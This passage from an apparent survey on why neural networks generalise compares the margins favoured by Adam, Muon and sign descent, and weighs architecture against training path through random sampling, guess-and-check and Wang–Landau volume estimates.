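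The theorem also requires the learning rate for a network of degree $p$ to fall faster than $t^{1/p-1}$, but slowly enough that the weights can still travel an unlimited distance. The rate must fall faster than $1/\sqrt t$ with two layers, and faster than $t^{-0.9}$ with ten. At these rates, the gradient changes slowly enough for the running averages to track it.

The same paper reports an experiment with such a schedule, using two-layer networks trained to tell even from odd digits in 2,048 MNIST images. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest L2 margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest L∞ margins, and Muon the largest spectral margin. ReLU networks showed the same pattern even though the theorem does not cover them.

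### Adam's margin depends on the learning-rate schedule

Many real runs keep the learning rate constant or lower it slowly. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, found that Adam, again with $\varepsilon = 0$, then behaves differently. For a network with three layers, their results are:

| Learning rate | Margin for which the limit is a KKT point |
|---|---|
| Falls faster than $t^{-0.67}$ | L∞, if the network is smooth |
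| Falls at a rate from $t^{-0.67}$ to $t^{-0.17}$ | L∞, if the gradient's direction converges and no component vanishes |
| Falls more slowly than $t^{-0.17}$, or stays constant | A weighted L2 margin, with weights that depend on the run |

The result in the last row arises because Adam keeps a running average, $v$, of each weight's squared gradients. With the usual setting, the contribution of old squared gradients shrinks by 0.1 per cent per step, so $\sqrt v$ can shrink by at most about 0.05 per cent per step. When the learning rate stays high, the gradient shrinks faster than $\sqrt v$ can, and large gradients from early in training continue to dominate $\sqrt v$. The ratios between different weights' $\sqrt v$ stop changing, and Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum and a fixed step-size multiplier for each weight.

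Gronich and Vardi used this to show that the final direction can depend on the starting weights. Suppose a deep linear network with one unit per layer is trained on the inputs (2, 1) and (100, 0), both labelled +1. The large input soon has such a high score that it contributes almost nothing to the gradient. But its early gradients remain in the denominator for the first coordinate's weight and slow that weight's growth for the rest of training. The size of those gradients depends on the starting weights. Gronich and Vardi could choose the data and starting weights to make training approach any direction within a region.

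No regulariser except a constant therefore describes the outcome in these width-one networks. For wider linear networks, no convex regulariser does, and that includes every squared norm. The single ReLU unit trained with squared error likewise has no useful regulariser.

In experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images, the learning rate that fell fastest gave the largest L∞ margin. Constant and nearly constant rates gave small L∞ margins that decreased during training.

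### Small constants change the limit

The gradients go to zero with the loss, so $\varepsilon$ eventually becomes much larger than $\sqrt v$. Adam then scales every component by almost the same factor, as gradient descent does. Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that a version of Adam with a positive $\varepsilon$ and no averaging of the gradient favours the L2 margin on homogeneous networks. Later authors usually set $\varepsilon$ to zero, arguing that in practice it is negligible throughout training.

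For the input (1, 2), the constant $\varepsilon$ changes the limit from (1, 1) to (1, 2), which reverses the label of (3, −2). But the reversal takes longer than any real training run. If we ignore the running averages, each weight moves by $\eta g/(|g|+\varepsilon)$ per step. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the weights move along (1, 1) until the gradient is about as small as $\varepsilon$, and the label changes only after about $7\times10^{15}$ steps.

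Gronich and Vardi's experiments are consistent with this. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and up to a million steps, the margins were similar to those with $\varepsilon = 0$ for most of training. Later, the L2 margin rose, and the L∞ margin fell under the schedules that decayed faster, but the schedules' ranking by L∞ margin stayed the same until the end.

Muon has a similar constant, $\varepsilon$, and it only approximates orthogonalisation, because doing it exactly takes a lot of compute. It divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the L2 norm of its entries) plus $\varepsilon$, then applies five Newton–Schulz steps, each of which uses a polynomial to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that with a fixed number of steps and a positive $\varepsilon$, Muon reaches the maximum Frobenius margin on separable linear problems,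 just as gradient descent does.

One of their examples has a single positive input, the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. From zero weights, the limits are:

| Version of Muon | Diagonal of the limiting direction |
|---|---|
| Exact orthogonalisation | (1, 1) |
| Five Newton–Schulz steps, $\varepsilon = 0$ | (0.69, 1.11) |
| Five Newton–Schulz steps, $\varepsilon > 0$ | (2, 1) |

The method in the middle row maximises neither margin, because the usual polynomial only brings singular values roughly to 1 and here overshoots on the smaller singular value. With $\varepsilon > 0$, the normalised gradient eventually becomes so small that the polynomial only multiplies it by a constant, about 485 after five steps. Wu and colleagues also showed that the method maximises the spectral margin if the number of Newton–Schulz steps grows logarithmically during training. With the usual polynomial, $\varepsilon$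 must also change with the gradient.

This theorem also describes a very late stage of training. With the default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-7}$, the polynomial acts like multiplication by a constant only when the gradient is well below $2\times10^{-10}$. For the logistic loss and inputs of norm 1, the proof without momentum also requires a learning rate below $10^{-9}$. The theorem means that the spectral limit is not guaranteed for Muon as people use it, but Muon may still stay close to exact orthogonalisation in a run of ordinary length.

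### Small batches change it too

A gradient from a few examples equals the full gradient on average, but its sign does not average to the sign of the full gradient. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (Li, Tang and Zou, 2026) gives a simple case where this prevents learning. Suppose the input (1, −0.1) has label +1 and the input (0.1, −1) has label −1. The inputs have the same signs but opposite labels, so sign descent on one example at a time moves the weights along (1, −1) for the first and (−1, 1) for the second. If the weights start at zero, they are always a multiple of (1, −1), which gives both inputs the same score, so training never classifies both correctly. The full gradient at zero points along (−1, −1), so sign descent on the whole dataset moves the weights along (1, 1), which classifies both inputs correctly.

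Momentum helps because it averages over batches before taking the sign. For linear classifiers, Li and colleagues proved that the method with momentum approaches an approximately maximal margin, and that larger batches or more momentum bring it closer to the maximum. With ten batches per epoch, their proof requires a momentum parameter above 0.999, but 0.99 was enough in their simulation, which used 200 examples in batches of 20.

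With a batch size of one and no momentum, spectral descent on a linear classifier is identical to normalised SGD. The gradient on one example has rank one, so setting its only nonzero singular value to 1 is the same as dividing the gradient by its length. Li and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this method approaches an average over examples rather than a maximum-margin separator. The frequency of each class affects that average, but not the margin.

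### Do Adam and Muon prefer simple functions less?

The margin does not directly measure how complex the learned function is. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the functions learned by two-layer ReLU networks. In one simulation, inputs labelled +1 came from clusters centred at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3), and inputs labelled −1 came from a cluster centred at (−0.375, 0). All three clusters had a standard deviation of 0.1.

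With gradient descent, the hidden units all lined up with the first coordinate, so the boundary between the classes was a straight line. With Adam, they pointed in three directions and the boundary was bent. The proofs replace Adam with sign descent, which explains the difference because it moves along both coordinates at the same speed, even though the slope along the second is usually smaller. For these clusters, the straight boundary in the theorem misclassifies about 0.6 per cent of new inputs and the bent one about 0.07 per cent. The proofs also assume unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights.

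Vasudeva and colleagues then tested real datasets with a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. Networks trained with Adam were more accurate than those trained with SGD on the group of examples where accuracy was lowest in Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. They do not claim that Adam is always better.

Muon can stop a linear network from learning in stages. In the earlier example, a two-layer linear network trained with gradient descent learns a pattern of strength 4 before one of strength 1. Under spectral descent on the full dataset, both patterns grow at the same speed until the network has fully learned the weak one, so there is no stage where it has learned only the strong one.

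However, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that noise from small batches can bring the order back. If a slope of 4 or 1 comes with random noise of standard deviation 10, its sign averages 0.31 or 0.08, which is almost the original ratio. With enough noise, the average step is therefore nearly proportional to the gradient. For the two patterns, starting from 0.001, their equations give:

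| Training | Share of the weak pattern learned when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.8% |
| Spectral descent, full dataset | 100% |
| Spectral descent, very noisy gradients | 19% |

The order returns, but the separation is much weaker than under gradient flow. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that their noise model may be too simple, because they saw sharper stages in a simulation with real batches. They also report that smaller batches gave representations of lower effective rank in vision and language models.

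Mini-batches do not always bring back the benefits of gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate four numbers into four vectors. There were seven input sources, each encoding the numbers differently, and seven output sources, but they trained the network on only 14 of the 49 pairs of sources. SGD found a shared solution of rank about 4 that also worked on the other 35 pairs. Spectral descent with mini-batches fitted the training pairs but failed on the others.

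They found a similar difference in a small transformer that continued sequences on a cycle of eight numbers. With a skip of 2, for example, a sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. The training data contained skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, the transformer continued sequences with the unseen skip of −2 nearly as well as those with a skip of 2, whereas with Muon it did poorly on the unseen skip.

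### The selected margin does not say which optimiser predicts better

The optimiser with the weaker simplicity bias did better on Vasudeva and colleagues' benchmarks but worse on these two tasks. Another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues shows how both can happen. They added one pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that indicated the digit, and varied its brightness. When the pixel was faint, the handwritten digit was the stronger feature, and networks trained with SGD relied on it for longer than networks trained with Muon. At their best point in training, the SGD networks therefore did better on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright enough, the SGD networks relied on the pixel first, and the Muon networks did better.

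Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, proved that the comparison can change even when the optimisers and their margins stay the same. They studied linear classifiers with many classes and included row normalisation, which moves each class's weight vector by the same Euclidean length at every step. When the class means and the noise are equally spread in all directions, row normalisation learns weight vectors that point along the class means. Full-batch Adam keeps only the signs of each mean's coordinates, so its weight vectors point about 37° away from the means on average. In high dimensions, row normalisation predicts better than both Adam and exact Muon.

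But Adam can predict better than row normalisation if the spread differs between coordinates in a similar way for the class means and the noise. Applying the same random rotation to the means and the noise makes row normalisation better again, with high probability. The rotation preserves all distances between the data points and changes only their alignment with the coordinate axes, which affects Adam's steps.

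## Is it the training path or the architecture that favours simple functions?

Different optimisers can reach different solutions on the same data, so the training path has some influence. But they all search the same weight space, and if most of the weights that fit the data express simple functions, almost any search will end at a simple function. To find out how much the path contributes, researchers compare trained networks with networks found without training, by drawing weights at random and keeping the draws that fit the data.

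### One unit with random weights

Suppose the three bits of the earlier example are written as −1 and 1, and a single unit outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ is positive and 0 otherwise. If the weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred at zero, only 14 of the 256 functions can occur. Six of them copy or invert a single bit, each with probability 10.8 per cent. The other eight take the majority of the three bits, in some cases after inverting one or more of them, each with probability 4.4 per cent. The unit copies the first bit whenever $w_1 > |w_2| + |w_3|$, and this region of weight space is larger than the region for the majority function.

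This unit can express two of the eight functions that fit the five training examples: "first bit" and "majority". Among random draws that fit the examples, 71 per cent express "first bit" and 29 per cent "majority". The table of eight weights, by contrast, made all eight functions equally likely.

So without any training, the architecture excludes six functions and favours the less sensitive of the remaining two. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then moves the weights towards the maximum-margin direction, which is (1, 0, 0) for these examples, so a long enough run ends at "first bit" from every start. Both the architecture and the training path favour the simple function here, and the dispute is about how much each contributes in real networks.

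### What random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* that the architecture favours simple functions. They call the rule that turns weights into functions the parameter-function map. Given a distribution over weights, this map determines the probability $P(f)$ that randomly drawn weights produce the function $f$.

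They estimated $P(f)$ for a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, functions of seven bits, and the network can express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The function ranked $r$ by frequency had a probability of roughly

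$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

which gives the most common function about 1 per cent of all draws. Extended to the rarest functions, the formula implies that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although ten billion draws can confirm only the first ten or so.

The frequent functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured complexity by how poorly the string compresses. The size of the shortest Boolean formula and two measures of sensitivity gave similar results. They also cite a general bound for maps from inputs to outputs, in which $\tilde K(f)$ is the approximate description length of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map:

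$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

The bound applies to simple maps that send many inputs to the same output. It implies that if such a map is biased, its likely outputs will be simple, but it doesn't prove that the map is biased.

Even if each simple function is more likely than each complex one, simple functions may be unlikely as a group, because complex functions far outnumber them. Suppose there are $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, each with a probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$. Together they have a probability proportional to $2^{(1-a)K}$. If $a = 1.5$, functions of complexity 20 are 32 times less likely as a group than functions of complexity 10. If $a = 0.5$, they are 32 times more likely as a group, even though each one is 32 times less likely than any function of complexity 10.

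*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) found both situations in the same architecture. It drew $10^8$ sets of weights for ten-layer tanh networks with Boolean inputs. Large weights put these networks into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. An individual simple function was still more likely there than an individual complex one, but the bias was too weak to outweigh the number of complex functions, so a typical draw was complex.

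### Which components make random networks simple?

If the preference depends on the size of the weights, it may also depend on other design choices. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many architectures and evaluated each network on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of the resulting function by the average frequency of its component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and how well its outputs compress. The three measures agreed closely.

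| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Keep it low |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1 | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Residual (skip) connections | Lower it |
| Width | None |
| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activations | Complexity rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Gating, which multiplies the outputs of units together | Raises it |

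Teney and colleagues found that nearly every ReLU network with random weights computed a simple function, whatever its depth and the size of its weights. They also built a network whose weights are the coefficients of waves at fixed frequencies. With random weights, its outputs looked like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network too, but they found the network practically useless, which is hard to explain if the preference for simplicity comes from gradient descent alone.

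Teney and colleagues then trained networks on a task in which the label depends on the sum of several integers modulo 10, 7 or 4. A smaller modulus makes the label alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks could fit the training data in all three versions but predicted new examples well only with modulus 10. Some networks with other activations learned all three if the researchers tuned a constant that scales the input to each activation. The best constant was larger for the faster-changing labels, and increasing it also made random networks more complex. Other activations failed at every setting, so matching a random network's complexity to the target's is not enough.

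Teney and colleagues tested whether networks end up simple only because they start simple. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that expressed a complex one. Training still ended at a simple function.

The same components matter in transformers. Teney and colleagues generated sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2, an early language model, with random rather than trained weights. The sequences were fairly compressible, more so when ReLU replaced the standard activation and less so when tanh or sine did.

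### Does SGD choose functions as a random draw would?

A preference in random networks could disappear once training begins. Whether it survives depends on how two probabilities compare for functions that fit a training set $S$:

- $P_B(f\mid S)$, the probability that random weights express $f$, given that they fit $S$.
- $P_{SGD}(f\mid S)$, the probability that SGD from a random start ends at $f$.

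The first is a Bayesian posterior, the distribution $P(f)$ updated on the training data. If the two are equal, SGD finds each function with the same probability as a Bayesian sampler, and the training path adds no bias of its own. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared them for the seven-bit network and found close agreement, with some scatter. They had to use Adam and another variant of SGD because plain SGD did not reach zero training error.

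Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on larger problems in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In the main experiment, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possibilities. They trained the network a million times with SGD on squared error, stopping each run as soon as it classified every training image correctly. They estimated $P_B$ by drawing functions from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide network with random weights, because drawing weights until a network fits 10,000 images is impossible.

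The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability under each method, and most of their probabilities agreed between methods to within a factor of ten. The table also includes results from a second experiment, which used 50 test images and randomised a fifth of the training labels.

| | Random sampling | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| True labels: average test error | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| True labels: share of samples whose function both methods found | 99.96% | 97.70% |
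| A fifth of labels random: average test error | 5.80% | 13.4% |
| A fifth of labels random: share of samples whose function both methods found | 99.3% | 24.3% |

Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by the sizes of regions in weight space. If the region that expresses one function is many orders of magnitude larger than the region for another, many more starting points probably lead to it. With noisy labels, the functions that fit are all fairly complex and their regions differ less in size, so the details of the optimiser matter more.

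The results with true labels support the architecture explanation, but less strongly than one might expect from the $10^{30}$ possible functions, because these are labellings of only 100 images, nearly all of them easy. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were almost independent, so one can estimate the probability of a whole labelling from the error rates on single images. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits will therefore agree on the most likely functions. The infinitely wide network also has a kernel fixed in advance, so the experiment mostly shows that learning new features made little difference on this task.

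The optimiser's settings also affected test error. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13 to 2.67 per cent, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order because they want to explain why error is near 2 per cent rather than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but these effects matter a great deal to someone who wants the best network.

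### Guess and check

A more direct test, called guess and check, uses actual networks. It draws weights at random until a draw fits the training data, then keeps that draw. The volume of a set of weights is its probability under such draws. The volume hypothesis is that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that predict new data well have far more volume than those that predict badly. Neyshabur and colleagues had assumed the opposite when they proposed that the preference for simple functions comes from the optimiser.

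The method takes an enormous amount of compute. If each draw labelled the examples uniformly at random, fitting 32 examples of two classes would take about four billion draws on average, and fitting 30 examples of ten classes would take $10^{30}$. Real networks can need more or fewer draws than this. Randomly drawn networks often give the same answer to every input, which makes a balanced training set harder to fit.

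Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported the first broad comparison of guess and check with gradient descent. According to Alexander and colleagues, guess and check predicted about as well as gradient descent in that comparison, and did better with wider networks. Teney and colleagues argue that the result depends on the architecture, since it does not hold for their network built from fixed waves.

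Peleg and Hein then repeated the comparison in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024). They trained with plain SGD on batches of two examples, without weight decay or data augmentation, and kept only the runs that reached zero training error. SGD predicted better than guess and check. Extra width helped SGD but not guess and check. Extra depth hurt both, but they treated this result with caution because it conflicts with most other evidence.

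Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, report that Peleg and Hein traced the earlier parity to the initialisation and the lack of loss normalisation. Without normalisation, two networks with equal loss may differ greatly in how firmly they separate the examples, because the loss depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction. Peleg and Hein's objection seems sound, but their experiments used at most 32 training examples and two classes, which leaves open what happens with more data.

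### A proof that width hurts and depth helps

Alexander and colleagues avoided the cost of sampling by proving results for matrix factorisation with a low-rank target.

Their first theorem is that as the factors get wider, guess and check becomes no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. In the earlier 2 by 2 matrix, whose three known entries are all 2, factors of width 1 would force the missing entry to be 2 as well. With width $k$, each entry is a sum of $k$ random products. As $k$ grows, the entries approach independent normal variables, so in the limit the known entries give no information about the missing entry. The missing entry then behaves like an unlabelled entry in the three-bit table.

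The theorem assumes that the weights are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution and scaled so that the outputs keep their size as the width $k$ grows. The activation must be antisymmetric, which allows tanh and the identity but not ReLU. For normally distributed weights, the advantage over an uninformed draw is at most of order $1/\sqrt k$. The tolerance for fitting the data stays fixed as $k$ grows, so the theorem does not rule out good predictions when a much stricter tolerance is used at each width.

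Earlier work had proved that gradient descent recovers the matrix when there are two linear layers and the measurements roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. Together, the results give a case where gradient descent is provably better than guess and check. But this advantage depends on a tiny start. The guarantee for gradient descent requires starting weights with variance at most of order $k^{-13.5}$, or about $10^{-27}$ at width 100. From a large start, gradient descent on wide factors can leave the unobserved entries nearly unchanged, as described earlier.

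Depth has the opposite effect. In the second theorem, the probability that guess and check fits the data but predicts badly falls at least as fast as $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of layers. A product of many random matrices is almost rank one, because small differences between directions compound. If each layer stretched one direction 20 per cent more than another, 30 layers would stretch it 237 times as much as the other. So a deep random draw has nearly the right structure before it is checked against any data.

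This theorem needs stronger conditions: linear activations, a target matrix of rank one and norm one, measurements that roughly preserve the size of matrices of rank up to two, and normally distributed weights rescaled so that their product has norm one. The target's rank matters most, because the product of many random matrices tends to be close to rank one. The theorem does not cover targets of higher rank.

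Alexander and colleagues tested both effects on rank-one 5 by 5 matrices with 15 measurements. Guess and check got worse as width increased and better as depth increased, up to ten layers. Gradient descent predicted well throughout with linear and tanh activations, but less well with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

### Counting networks instead of drawing them

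The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics, estimates the size of regions too rare for random draws to hit. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied it to a small network that classified points on a spiral. Among weights that fit the training data, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it rose with network depth.

Yang and colleagues (2026) used a related technique with more training data. According to Pakman and colleagues, Yang's team found that the most common accuracy or loss among weights that fit the training data well was often at least as good as that of carefully tuned SGD, although in one example the effect disappeared in wide enough networks. This seemed to contradict Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suspected that training set size explained the difference, so they tested sizes in between.

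One study used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, so volume can be measured by counting networks. The base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks. The aim was to find the density of states $g(A, Q)$, the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$.

The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates these numbers with a random walk. Suppose that for every network with 80 per cent test accuracy there are 1,000 with 70 per cent. A plain random walk would spend almost all its time in the larger group. If it accepts moves from the smaller group to the larger only one time in 1,000, it spends equal time in both. The algorithm does not know the ratio in advance, so it learns it as follows:

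1. Flip a few weights at random (here usually between three and nine) and compute the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min\big(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$, using the current estimates.
3. Multiply the estimate for the group the walk is now in by a factor $f$, which makes further visits to that group less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all groups about equally often, replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$ and continue, so that the estimates become finer.

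Several walks ran in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours. To limit computing time, Pakman and colleagues restricted their estimates to networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a range about ten percentage points wide around the peak.

Among networks with no training errors, the counts fell so steeply on either side of the peak that guess and check would almost always land near it. They therefore compared the accuracy at the peak with that of gradient training. For the base model, trained on all the examples at once, the test accuracies in per cent were:

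| Data | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 |

The gap fell sharply between 30 and 300 examples in every network tested. From 300 to 600 examples, it widened in 4 of 12 comparisons, which included a deeper and a wider network and both full-batch and mini-batch training. On MNIST, for instance, it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network with full-batch training.

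Gradient training stayed ahead in every case, by at least 5.4 points. Whether its lead shrinks with more training examples also depends on how we measure it. With the base model on MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient training at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. This ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Part of the narrowing in points on MNIST comes from both methods having fewer errors left to remove.

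Even so, random sampling does much better than guessing, which would score 10 per cent. With 600 MNIST examples, random sampling reaches 75.0 per cent accuracy, and gradient training adds 13.5 points. With 30 examples, random sampling reaches only 28.5 per cent, and gradient training adds 30.2 points. In these networks, the architecture and the data together account for most of the accuracy once there are a few hundred examples, but the training path always matters.

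Mini-batch noise does not seem to explain the training path's effect, since full-batch training had the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both versions used Adam with a method that stores continuous weights and rounds them to $\pm1$ when computing outputs, so "gradient training" here differs from plain gradient descent. Pakman and colleagues leave larger networks with continuous weights to future work. Until someone tests those networks, the idea that the gap would close at ordinary dataset sizes is a guess.

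Their results on width also disagree with Peleg and Hein's, since random sampling usually did better with the wider network. Alexander and colleagues' theorem does not settle this, because it excludes ReLU. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the particular networks and datasets.

### Volume and simplicity are not rival explanations

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is better seen as a consequence of simplicity bias than as an alternative to it. The architecture and the weight distribution fix how often random weights produce each function. Large regions of weight space don't explain good predictions by themselves, because whether a function predicts well depends on the true labels of new inputs, which neither the weights nor the training set determine.

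The single unit at the start of this section shows the difference. "First bit" takes up 71 per cent of the volume that fits the five examples. If the true function is "first bit", most of the volume predicts perfectly and the volume hypothesis holds. If the true function is "majority", most of the volume gets two of the three unlabelled inputs wrong, and the hypothesis fails, although not one weight has changed. Large volume goes with good predictions only when the true function is one that the architecture favours. (A later section covers the guarantees that follow when the true function has a high probability under random weights.)

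### Sharp minima, flat minima and more data

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimated the volume of the region of low training loss around individual trained networks, without regard to test accuracy. From the trained weights, they moved in 500 random directions and recorded the distance $r$ at which the training loss passed a threshold, usually 0.1. With $n$ weights, the estimated volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$. In 1,000 dimensions, increasing $r$ by 10 per cent multiplies the volume by more than $10^{41}$, so small differences in flatness produce enormous differences in volume. The estimate is rough because it misses any part of the region that a straight line from the trained weights cannot reach without crossing the threshold, and because it depends almost entirely on the largest $r$.

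They first trained networks on correct examples plus some mislabelled ones. These networks fit the correct examples but predicted badly, and nearly always had a smaller volume than networks trained on the correct examples alone. That agrees with the volume hypothesis and with the usual view that flat minima predict well.

When Fan and colleagues added correctly labelled data, the network generalised better but its solution had a smaller volume, which is a less familiar result. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images scored 97.7 per cent on the test set, against 67.5 per cent for one trained on only 60. They measured both volumes using the loss on the 60 images alone, which the first network also fits. The small training set therefore has an excellent solution, but it is sharp, and training on that set never finds it.

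More data shrinks both regions, but the poor solution's region shrinks much faster because that solution does not fit the new examples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, when volume was measured using the loss on a given dataset, the network trained on that dataset always had a larger volume than networks trained on more data. The longest radius shrank as a power of the dataset size. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the exponent was −0.18, so ten times as much data shortened the radius by about a third.

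The volume hypothesis predicts these measurements, but they don't show whether the architecture or the training path is responsible, because finite steps and label noise also steer gradient descent away from sharp minima.

Training can move a network from a larger region to a smaller one. Fan and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97 and followed one until it grokked. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, test accuracy rose dramatically, and the volume around the weights shrank steadily. Fan and colleagues reconcile this with the volume hypothesis by noting that training finds the larger region first, and that many small regions may add up to a large total. But nobody has counted those regions, and the size of a region cannot explain why training left a larger one for a smaller one. They used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which may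 have driven the change.

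## Which functions do trained networks fail to learn although the data allow them?

Researchers have built several training sets that each fit two or more known functions, to see which function the networks did not learn. In some cases, no amount of additional data of the same kind would help, while in others the networks just need longer training.

### A bit that never changes

If bits are written as −1 and 1, and $x_1 = 1$ in every training example, then $x_1x_2$ and $x_2$ agree on all the training data but disagree on every input with $x_1 = -1$. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied cases like this, where the training data include every input of one kind and none of another. They found that networks tend to learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, which here is $x_2$ rather than $x_1x_2$.

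We can define "lowest degree" exactly by writing each function that fits the training data as a polynomial and adding up its squared coefficients at each degree. The minimum-degree solution has the smallest sum at the highest degree, with ties broken at the next degree down, and so on. There is always exactly one such function. In the earlier three-bit example, it is "first bit".

The proof that covers $x_1x_2$ concerns random features models, in which the hidden units keep their random incoming weights and training changes only the output weights. As in any linear model, training from zero on the squared error finds the smallest-norm output weights that fit the data. With $d$ input bits, a typical hidden unit contains $x_2$ with a coefficient of order $1/\sqrt d$ and $x_1x_2$ with a coefficient of order $1/d$. Representing $x_1x_2$ therefore requires output weights with a squared norm of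 order $d^2$, compared with $d$ for $x_2$. Ignoring constants, the smallest-norm fit puts a share of $1/(d+1)$ on $x_1x_2$, which is 6 per cent with 15 bits and 1 per cent with 100. This share goes to zero as $d$ grows, so training from zero excludes $x_1x_2$ in the limit.

This depends on the activation. If each unit squares its input, products of two bits appear as strongly as single bits, and the preference for $x_2$ disappears. With ReLU, the preference for low degree remains but is weaker.

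| Model | Evidence that it learns the minimum-degree solution |
|---|---|
| Random features, suitable activation | Proved for targets that use a fixed number of bits, as the total number of bits grows |
| Diagonal linear, two or more layers | Proved for linear targets and a small start |
| Fully connected linear, two layers | Proved for linear targets, a small start and a larger output layer |
| Transformer that attends in both directions | Observed |
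| Fully connected, four hidden layers | Observed, but the higher-degree term keeps some weight |
| Transformer that attends only to earlier positions | Observed for most positions of the relevant bits, not all |

The results for linear networks concern a bit that is always 1 and could therefore serve as a constant. The network learns the constant through its output bias instead of using the bit. These results don't cover $x_1x_2$, because a linear network cannot express a product.

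In one experiment, the target was $x_1x_2$ and the training set contained every 15-bit input except those with $x_1 = x_2 = -1$. The minimum-degree solution is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which matches the product on all the training inputs but gives −3 on the missing ones, where the product is 1. Over ten runs, transformers with two-way attention learned a function very close to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$.

The exceptions depend on the architecture and on the number of irrelevant bits in the input. Abbe and colleagues removed the position information from a transformer and let each position attend only to earlier ones. When they froze the first of 16 bits and the target was its product with the second, the product kept 55 per cent of the weight on average. When they froze the second bit instead, the product kept almost none. A transformer with two-way attention almost recovered the product of four bits, one of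 them frozen, when the input contained only those four. When a few irrelevant bits were added, it learned the minimum-degree solution instead.

More data with $x_1 = 1$ would change nothing, because the training set already contains every such input. Examples with $x_1 = -1$ would rule out the solution $x_2$, because it does not fit them.

### Longer problems

Abbe and colleagues use the same result to explain why networks trained on short problems often fail on longer ones. Their example is the parity function, the product of all the bits, with training limited to inputs that have at most $r$ entries equal to −1. Exactly one function of degree $r$ or less fits these examples, and it is very inaccurate on other inputs. For 15 bits and $r = 6$, its mean squared error is above 9 million, although parity only takes the values −1 and 1. In their experiments with fully connected networks, the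 parity term shrank and lower-degree terms grew as they lowered $r$.

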